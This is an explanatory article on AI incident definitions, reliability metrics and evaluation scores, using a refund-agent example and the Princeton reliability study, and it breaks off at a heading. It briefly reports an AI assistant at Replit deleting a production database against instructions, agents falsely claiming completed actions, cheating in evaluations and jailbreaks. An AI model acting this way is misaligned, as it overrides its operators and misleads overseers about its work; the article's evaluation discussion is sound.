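# Public reporting of AI incidents, reliability and evaluation results, and why capability scores are not enough

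## What is published about an AI system, and what counts as an incident

Companies that train AI systems publish test scores when they release them. Outside researchers run further tests, and once people are using a system, users, journalists, regulators and the company itself may record what went wrong. These records cover different aspects of the system's performance, and a system can do very well in one and badly in another.

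The difference matters most for agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It can look up an order, edit a file or pay out money, then use the result to choose its next step. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with an online shop's refund requests could look for four kinds of record.

### Four kinds of record

The most familiar published result is the capability score, the share of tasks in a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, that a system completes correctly. An agent that passes 90 of 100 tasks scores 90%. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sketches one such task for a customer service agent. A frustrated customer wants a refund, and automatic checks establish whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation. These checks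 need to cover the shop's final records as well as what the agent reports, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

In such a test, the model works within a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. A test of "an agent" therefore tests a model and an agent harness working together. The terms vary between sources. Anthropic uses "scaffold" as another word for the agent harness, whereas Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from.

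A score of 90% leaves open whether the agent fails on the same ten requests every time or on a different ten, and whether a failure means a clumsy email or an emptied account. Reliability measurements address this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divided reliability into four dimensions, which they took from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people:

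- Consistency: does the agent do the same thing when it gets the same request again?
- Robustness: does it still cope when the customer words the request differently, or the payment service times out?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match its results, so that staff know which refunds to check?
- Safety, in a deliberately narrow sense: how bad are the consequences when it fails?

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Recoverability is roughly whether the system can return to a sound state after an error, and governability is roughly whether people can keep it under control.

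An evaluation is any structured test of a system, so a benchmark run is one kind of evaluation. Developers also test for risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether it deceives its users, or whether its safeguards can be bypassed. An evaluation report describes what the testers tried, under what conditions, and what happened. The best-known kind is the system card, which a developer writes and publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer decides how much detail to include.

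An incident report describes something that happened in the world rather than in a test. Rabanser and colleagues mention the case of Replit, a coding platform whose AI assistant deleted a live production database containing real data, despite instructions not to. An event gets reported only if somebody notices it, thinks it worth recording and finds somewhere to send the report.

| Record | Question it answers | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
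|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | What share of a fixed set of tasks does the system complete? | The developer; independent testers | At release, with later runs by outsiders | Usually anyone |
| Reliability measurement | How steadily and predictably does it perform, and how bad are its failures? | Researchers; companies testing for their own use | Before or after release | Anyone, if the tester publishes |
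| Evaluation report | What did testers look for, how, and what did they find? | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Around release | Anyone, for a system card; internal reports stay inside the company |
| Incident report | What happened, whom did it affect, and what part did the system play? | The developer, the company using the system, a user, a victim, a journalist | After the event | Depends on where the report goes |

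### Incidents, hazards and near misses

AI incidents have no agreed definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus as of July 2025, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the main definitions still conflicted a year later. Two of these definitions are worth comparing because large public collections of incidents use them.

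One definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to injury or damage to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes financial loss. An event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms, but has not, is an AI hazard. A near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not, is therefore a hazard, not an incident. The OECD kept both definitions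 in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which proposes a standard format for reports.

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, a public archive. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a part. "Near harm" includes near misses, and "alleged" means that the database records what public sources claim without establishing every fact.

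Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent for a €40 refund on a pair of headphones, and the agent sends €4,000. An accounts clerk looking through the day's payments for another reason notices the amount and cancels the transfer before it clears, so nobody loses anything.

The OECD would class this event as a hazard because the listed harm, loss of the shop's money, could plausibly have followed but did not. The AI Incident Database would probably class it as an incident. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm where the system set off a chain of events that could readily have done damage and something independent of the system stopped it. In their similar example, a bank employee steps in just before the victim of a voice-cloning scam transfers money. The classification is uncertain because an editor would also need a public source and would have to accept that the event was more than the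 routine trouble caused by a product that makes mistakes.

Small changes to the story can change how it is classified. If the clerk had been on holiday and the customer had spent the money, it would be an incident under both definitions. Suppose instead that the shop's software holds every refund above €500 until a manager approves it, and the manager refuses this one. Under the database's guide, this would usually not count as a near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. The OECD definition has no such exception, so the blocked payment could still be a hazard. A clerk whose job is to check the agent's refunds is harder to classify. The guide allows an "AI system" to include human operators and workflows, so the clerk is arguably part of the system rather than someone outside it who intervened.

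The definitions differ on development as well as near misses. The OECD definition includes the development of a system, and Perset and Aranda mention training on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright before anyone has used the product. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to record an event merely because somebody collected data for training. The AI must have helped cause the harm, and their working test is whether the same harm would probably have happened without it.

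Wei and Heim use "hazard" differently from the OECD. For them, it is a condition of the system and the first step in a sequence. In the shop, the hazard might be that the agent never compares a refund with the price of the order. Connecting that agent to the payment system creates what they call a situation. The €4,000 transfer is then a near miss if the clerk catches and cancels it, and a harm event if she does not. Wei and Heim count both as incidents, whereas the OECD classes the near miss as a hazard.

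Legal categories are narrower still. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already occurred, while California's "critical safety incident" also includes some kinds of deception by a model before any harm occurs.

### Flaws, failed tasks and outages

People often use "incident" for three other things, which makes it hard to tell what a count of incidents includes.

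*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw can exist before anyone is harmed. Security specialists say "vulnerability" where safety engineers say "hazard", and the paper defines the two terms nearly identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident. If the refund agent accepts any customer's claim to have paid €4,000, the flaw exists from the day the shop switches the agent on. An incident occurs when a customer exploits the flaw and the shop loses money. A researcher who demonstrates the trick on a test account has found a flaw, and the AI Incident Database would ordinarily file the demonstration as an "issue", its separate category for harm that has yet to occur or come to light.

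A failed task is a wrong result in a test. For example, an agent may send €4,000 in a simulated shop. The grader marks the attempt as a failure and the benchmark score drops a little, but no real customer or money is involved. Atherton and McGregor presume that benchmark failures and model errors are out of scope if they stay inside testing or private drafting and have no consequential use. This is one reason nobody can convert a benchmark's failure rate into an expected number of incidents. Most failures in use do no harm either, and whether one does depends on what the agent was allowed to do and who was watching.

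During a service outage, the system is unavailable. Even if thousands of customers complain that the refund agent is down, the AI Incident Database treats this as ordinary inconvenience unless somebody documents serious consequences. The OECD's list of harms would cover some outages more directly because it includes disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI malfunction that interrupted a power grid would qualify even if it caused no other harm.

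Authors differ on what counts as an incident. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as any real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. If a chatbot breaks its developer's content rules in a live conversation without harming anyone, that could be an incident under their definition but usually not under the OECD's.

### Reporting, sharing and public disclosure

When a company writes up an event, the reporting channel determines who sees the document. Much of what is called reporting does not involve the public.

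The clearest account of the channels for sharing information about AI risks and incidents is an industry brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The Forum is an association of companies that develop the most capable models, and the brief lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. The brief defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body that a qualifying event has occurred. Reporting is one-way, happens within a set period after the event, and is generally required by a law or agreement. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, typically before anything has gone wrong. It depends on trust, because companies hold back if they expect a penalty or a lawsuit to follow.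 Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

None of the three is public disclosure. A regulator can receive every report the law requires without publishing any of them. Wei and Heim treat what happens after a report arrives as a separate choice, in which the recipient may share the information with selected parties, disclose it publicly, carry out an audit or take regulatory action.

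Sharing among developers is even less open. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief gives no examples, so outsiders have no evidence beyond the Forum's own statement.

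The Forum also argues that near misses and other less serious warning signs mostly belong in voluntary channels, because too many minor reports could make the serious ones easy to miss. That worry is reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that a broad reporting duty would bind, and a near miss reported only through their own channel does not have to reach a regulator or anyone else outside it.

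Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate in some way with other organisations, but recipients do not pass reports on by default. An outsider who discovers a jailbreak (wording that gets a model past its safeguards) that works on several companies' models has to tell each company separately.

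The shop's €4,000 near miss would probably not enter any of these channels. It falls outside the EU's category because no money was lost, and an ordinary payment error is far smaller than the large-scale dangers covered by the Forum's agreement. The shop might send the developer a support ticket. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a collection that draws on news articles and probably holds only a subset of all events, so the cancelled refund would be included only if a news outlet reported it. The AI Incident Database can use a first-hand social media post when there is no better evidence, but the clerk would have to write one.

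## What a capability score leaves out

Faulty test questions and differences between harnesses distort many published scores. Even when the tasks are fair and the grader makes no mistakes, a score of 90% is still an average, and agents that behave very differently can have the same average.

### The same 90%, with different failures

Two refund agents, A and B, can both score 90% but fail in different ways. Agent A fails every request that involves a foreign currency, a tenth of the total, and always gets the rest right. Agent B has a one-in-ten chance of failing any request, whatever the currency, and the same chance each time it retries.

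Nobody can tell A from B by running each task once. Repeated runs separate them, and engineers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

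and the figure for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. For Agent A, p is 1 on nine tasks in ten and 0 on the rest, so extra attempts change nothing. For Agent B, p is 0.9 everywhere.

| | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (always fails the same tenth) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agent B (fails any task one time in ten) | 0.90 | 1.00 (0.99999) | 0.59 |

If B tries each request five times, it will almost certainly get any particular request right at least once, but it will get about 40% of requests wrong at least once.

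The shop can work around A's weakness by having staff handle the foreign-currency refunds and leaving A the other nine-tenths, on which it makes no mistakes. This works only if somebody finds the pattern and staff can recognise such requests before A acts on them. With B, no rule identifies in advance which requests staff should handle, so someone has to check every refund. The shop then saves little unless checking a refund is much quicker than processing it.

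B is the better agent when wrong attempts do no harm and right ones are easy to recognise. A programmer with good automatic tests can let B try five times and keep the version that passes, while A would fail the same tasks all five times. For a yes-or-no decision, the shop could run B five times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99% of the time if the errors were independent. But five runs cost five times as much as one, and voting cannot reverse a payment the agent has already sent.

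Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models' abilities, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in that last third, its average would be 50%, its pass@5 about 66% and its pass^5 about 34%.

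Some developers now publish pass^k-style figures. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of analysis on real spreadsheets and reports. This standard is more demanding than the usual single attempt, but it doesn't show the model's single-attempt accuracy. That could be as low as 62.5%, if the model always fails the other questions, or as high as about 91%, if it is equally likely to get each question right (0.91^5 is about 0.62). Readers need both numbers to tell whether the model fails consistently on some questions or occasionally on all of them.

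### The same 95%, with different damage

Agents C and D each handle a million refund requests and complete 95% of them, so each fails 50,000 times. Most failures are a nuisance, such as a confusing email or a refund that staff have to redo, but some are severe, such as an emptied account. C has 5 severe failures (one in 10,000 of its failures), while D has 500 (one in 100).

At invented prices of €5 in staff time for an ordinary failure and €20,000 for a severe one, C's failures would cost the shop about €350,000 and D's about €10.2 million.

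Raising D's score may not close the gap with C. Suppose D's developer raises the score to 99% and one in 100 failures is still severe. D now fails 10,000 times, and 100 of those failures are severe, twenty times as many as C has. If the developer fixed only harmless mistakes, all 500 severe failures would remain even though the score rose by four points.

An ordinary benchmark would probably not reveal the difference. D fails severely about once in 2,000 tasks, so a run of 100 tasks has a 95% chance of containing no severe failure. Testers would need about 6,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a severe failure from D, and about 600,000 for C. They would also need to record how bad each failure was, because a pass-or-fail mark doesn't show severity. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary file-management agents of equal accuracy: one misfiles documents and the other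 permanently deletes them.

A capability score does limit how often an agent can fail severely, since severe failures are a subset of all failures. An agent that scores 95% could fail severely on up to 50,000 tasks in a million, which is too many to be reassuring, while one that scores 99.999% could do so on at most 10, even if every failure were severe. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work at an accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it, though they list this as something they could be wrong about.

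### Half the time, or four times in five

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, depends heavily on the success rate used to calculate it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025) proposed it as a way to express a model's ability in human terms. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can run unattended. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% chance of success.

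In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that its task suite cannot measure reliably beyond 16 hours. The 80% horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary source whose figure deserves some caution. On these figures, the tasks the model can complete 80% of the time are at most about a fifth as long as those it can complete half the time. The ratio is similar for GPT-5, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

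An 80% success rate is still far too low for paying out money, but the task lengths that METR's curve gives for higher success rates should not be treated as measurements. The curve is logistic, so the log odds of success fall in a straight line as the log of task length rises. For GPT-5, moving from even odds to odds of 4 to 1 divides the task length by about 5.5. Extending the line from even odds to 99 to 1 divides it by about 280, leaving tasks of half a minute. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a real 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. Even the 80% figure is not an independent check, because the curve has only two parameters and does not fit its top and bottom separately.

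The assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming this. He found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

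METR's researchers warn that a 50% horizon does not mean people can hand over all tasks shorter than that horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. They also warn that doubling the horizon does not halve the human work, because an agent that fails less often on longer tasks may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

METR's time horizon also has little to do with how severe an agent's mistakes are. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR itself admits very few of its tasks punish mistakes. The horizon varies with the kind of work, too. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

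### More code, somewhat more software

Software is a good place to check whether high scores translate directly into finished work, because programmers took up AI tools early and in large numbers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two later produced.

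Commits, the bundles of changes that programmers record as they work, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. The number of projects rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the autonomous agents, which cannot release software directly. It is therefore fairer to compare the 30% rise in releases with the 140% rise in commits, which is still a wide gap.

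The effect shrank at each stage of the work. With the agents that work alongside a developer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review) by 65%, and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that follows writing the code. They estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for the effort of reviewing, merging and releasing it, and in their model even an unlimited supply of code would increase output by only a limited amount. In the four large app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

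This is good evidence that the number of finished products falls far short of what agents' success at tasks would suggest. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because people would have to test, polish and market even flawless code, and the study could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. It is unknown how much of the shortfall exists because reviewers must catch the agents' mistakes. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may follow a different pattern.

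Other recent evidence supports the same conclusion, although each piece is narrow. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave six models some of its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. METR widened its tests in November 2026 and published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but that the models designed no new evaluations METR's staff found useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's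 internal data that the 80% horizon on real research work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

Capability scores are incomplete partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade. These tasks have a clear goal and a checkable answer, and developers can train models on similar ones. Much paid work has neither, so even an accurate score on the checkable part does not measure the rest.

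### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), OpenAI researchers Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that accuracy scores also shape how models behave. They observed that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

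Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Each can reliably answer 600 and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing any of the others correctly. The model that always guesses gets about 640 right and 360 wrong, for a score of 64%. The model that leaves the other 400 blank scores 60% and gets nothing wrong. The first model ranks higher on a leaderboard, but a shop would much rather use the second to answer customers' questions about its refund policy, because customers may act on a false answer stated confidently.

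OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to show what accuracy alone leaves out. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, answering 24% of the questions correctly against 22% for a small version of GPT-5. But o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time, while the GPT-5 model was wrong only 26% of the time because it declined to answer about half the questions.

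The paper's remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the right penalty is t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then gains p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points per wrong answer. In the example above, the guesser's score would fall to 640 − 1,080 = −440, while the model that declined would keep its 600.

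The argument about incentives rests on simple arithmetic and is hard to dispute. The larger claim, that this style of scoring is a main reason models keep inventing facts, is harder to establish because outsiders cannot see how much developers tune their models to particular benchmarks. Penalizing wrong answers also requires someone to choose a threshold, and the right one for a trivia question is wrong for a medical one. Publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately lets readers apply their own threshold.

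### What scores are good for

People still use capability scores despite these criticisms, partly because the alternatives are slow and laborious. METR's full evaluation of one model involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes one to two weeks, including the time people spend checking whether the agent cheated. A benchmark with an automatic grader takes much less work, so outsiders can repeat it for every new model and publish the results side by side.

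Capability scores also make models easy to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ranking is informative, but the order changes with the subject. Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so a company that used the overall index to choose between them for coding would pick the weaker model.

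Capability scores are most useful for deciding which dangers to examine more closely. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that people will use to assess the risks of autonomous AI. For these risks, even an unreliable ability can be concerning. Someone who wants to break into a computer system, and can try repeatedly without getting caught, cares about pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) rather than pass^k (the chance that all k succeed). If a model succeeds in only 1% of attempts, 500 independent attempts give about a 99% chance of at least one success. A shop owner would reject a model this unreliable, but a safety team would want to test its safeguards.

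Good conduct also tends to improve with capability, at least in part. In the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, the most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules in a simulated customer service job, though larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. A model can go wrong at many points in a long task, so one that completes more long tasks must be avoiding or repairing more errors. A rising score is therefore a reason to expect some improvement in reliability, but not to assume how much or in which respect.

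### Which conclusions a score supports

An accurate score is evidence that a system can do tasks of the kind tested, with the harness used, at least some of the time. Scores can also rank systems on those tasks if the systems ran under the same conditions and the gap is bigger than chance would produce. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score of 90% has a standard error of about three points, so a rival at 92% may be no better. The uncertainty can be far larger. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

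The size of a gain is harder to interpret than its direction. Fithian's result means that a tenfold increase in horizon can be a modest step or a large one, depending on where it starts. The same caution applies to percentage scores. A nine-point gain removes 90% of failures if the score starts at 90%, but only 18% if it starts at 50%.

A score alone does not justify letting the system work unsupervised, even on tasks that resemble the benchmark. The shop would also need reliability measurements for that. A score of 90% by itself is a reason to try the agent on refunds that a person approves.

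## How reliability is measured before release

Reliability tests take more work than capability tests because testers have to repeat each task under several conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic this way. They released their study in February 2026 and published a corrected version at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The correction changed the formula behind one of the study's main findings.

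### Twelve metrics

The Princeton team split its four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What testers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure when the agent repeats a task |
| | Action mix | How often each type of action occurs in each run |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions in each run |
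| | Resource use | Cost, time and number of calls in each run |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, against normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, against normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy when the request is reworded, against normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence against the actual success rate |
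| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes against confidence on failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence on each task against the result of that task |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks in which the agent broke a rule against all tasks |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations were, in tasks that had any |

For outcome consistency, let p be the share of an agent's runs on one task that succeed. Each task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the metric only makes sense alongside an accuracy score.

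The two action metrics measure how consistently the agent gets to its result. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy, pays and sends an email. The next time, it checks the policy before looking up the order. The two runs score 1 for their mix of actions, which is the same. For the order of actions, testers count the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other and divide by the length of the longer one. Here, two edits out of four actions give a score of 0.5. An auditor trying to establish why a payment went out would care about the difference in order. Resource consistency falls as costs vary more. If the standard deviation of the cost is half the average cost, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

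The three robustness metrics are ratios. For prompts,

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded requests ÷ accuracy on the original requests,

with a ceiling of 1. An agent that gets 80% of requests right in their original wording and 72% after rewording scores 0.90. The ratio uses only the totals, which is a weakness. If rewording makes the agent fail ten requests that it used to get right and succeed on ten that it used to get wrong, it still scores 1, although a fifth of the results may have changed.

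Two more refund agents, E and F, illustrate predictability. Each handles 100 refunds and gets 90 right. E reports 90% confidence after every refund. F reports 95% after each refund it got right and 55% after each one it got wrong.

To measure calibration, testers sort the tasks into bands by stated confidence. In each band they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of tasks the agent got right, and then they average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of tasks:

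calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in band b and N is the total. E is perfectly calibrated and scores 1. F scores 1 − (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55) = 0.90, because it was slightly too modest about its successes and far too confident about its mistakes.

Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success, with ties conventionally counting as half. The Brier score combines both properties. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the Princeton version is

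1 − the average of (c − y)².

| | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 90% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Agent F | 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

F has the worse calibration but is much more useful to the shop. If staff check every refund on which F is less than 95% confident, they check ten refunds and catch all ten mistakes. With E they would have to check all 100. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, and it is the only measure of predictability in the Princeton team's overall score.

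For safety, compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. When it did break one, testers weight the worst violation in that task at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The harm score is 1 minus the average of those weights, and

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 of 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same score as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1 of 100 tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99).

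### Two benchmarks, five runs

The February version covered 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Rabanser and colleagues ran them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA tests general assistants, and the set they used has 165 questions. The agent has to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps, and an automatic grader checks its short answer against the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team kept only the other 26.

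Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. Many products run at a higher temperature, so the researchers warn that their results may overstate how reliable agents are in practice.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five rewordings of every request in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. For the environment test, the researchers renamed data fields and changed date and time formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the full record of the task and judged whether the agent had broken any rules, for instance by refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

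The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. Software injected a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of the agent's tool calls. But in the code printed in the paper, the same software then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens for 10.5% of faults, or about 2.1% of all calls. An agent that made 20 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing even one error.

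The final version covers 15 models released over 24 months. It drops several older models and adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of which came out in May 2026. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are also not included. It is therefore unknown whether the findings hold for the strongest current models.

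### A formula that scored every mixed task zero

In the February version, outcome consistency did not measure what the paper said it did. The formula divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), which the paper described as the largest variance possible at a success rate of p, and subtracted the ratio from 1. This was meant to separate consistency from accuracy.

When every result is either pass or fail, however, the variance is always the same multiple of p(1 − p). The researchers used the usual sample variance, which for five runs is exactly 1.25 × p(1 − p). Every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the code raised to 0. A four-to-one split and a three-to-two split both counted as totally inconsistent, so the metric measured only the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

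Some tables on the dashboard appear to predate the correction. In Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the leading agents have outcome scores of 0.77, 0.65, 0.69 and 0.58. These equal 20, 17, 18 and 15 tasks out of 26, as expected if the scores count unanimous tasks.

Four readers independently pointed out the mistake, and the final version uses (2p − 1)². This formula fixes the problem by dividing the variance by 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have. Princeton University attributes the mistake to the sample estimate of the variance, but replacing only that estimate would not have changed the scores. The variance of the five observed results is exactly p(1 − p), so dividing it by p(1 − p) gives 1, and every task with both passes and failures would still score 0.

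The new formula no longer separates consistency from accuracy as the old one was meant to. Over many runs, an agent with the same chance of success on every task would score 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%. With only five runs, luck also raises the score, because random results sometimes all match. The average score is then (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5, where p is the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores about 0.2. Agent B, which has a one-in-ten chance of failing any refund, would score about 0.71, while Agent A, which always fails the same tenth of refunds, would score 1.

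Rabanser and colleagues reported in February that outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%, depending on the model. These old figures are still meaningful if readers take them as the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. On that reading, even the most consistent model gave mixed results on about a quarter of its tasks.

### What improved and what did not

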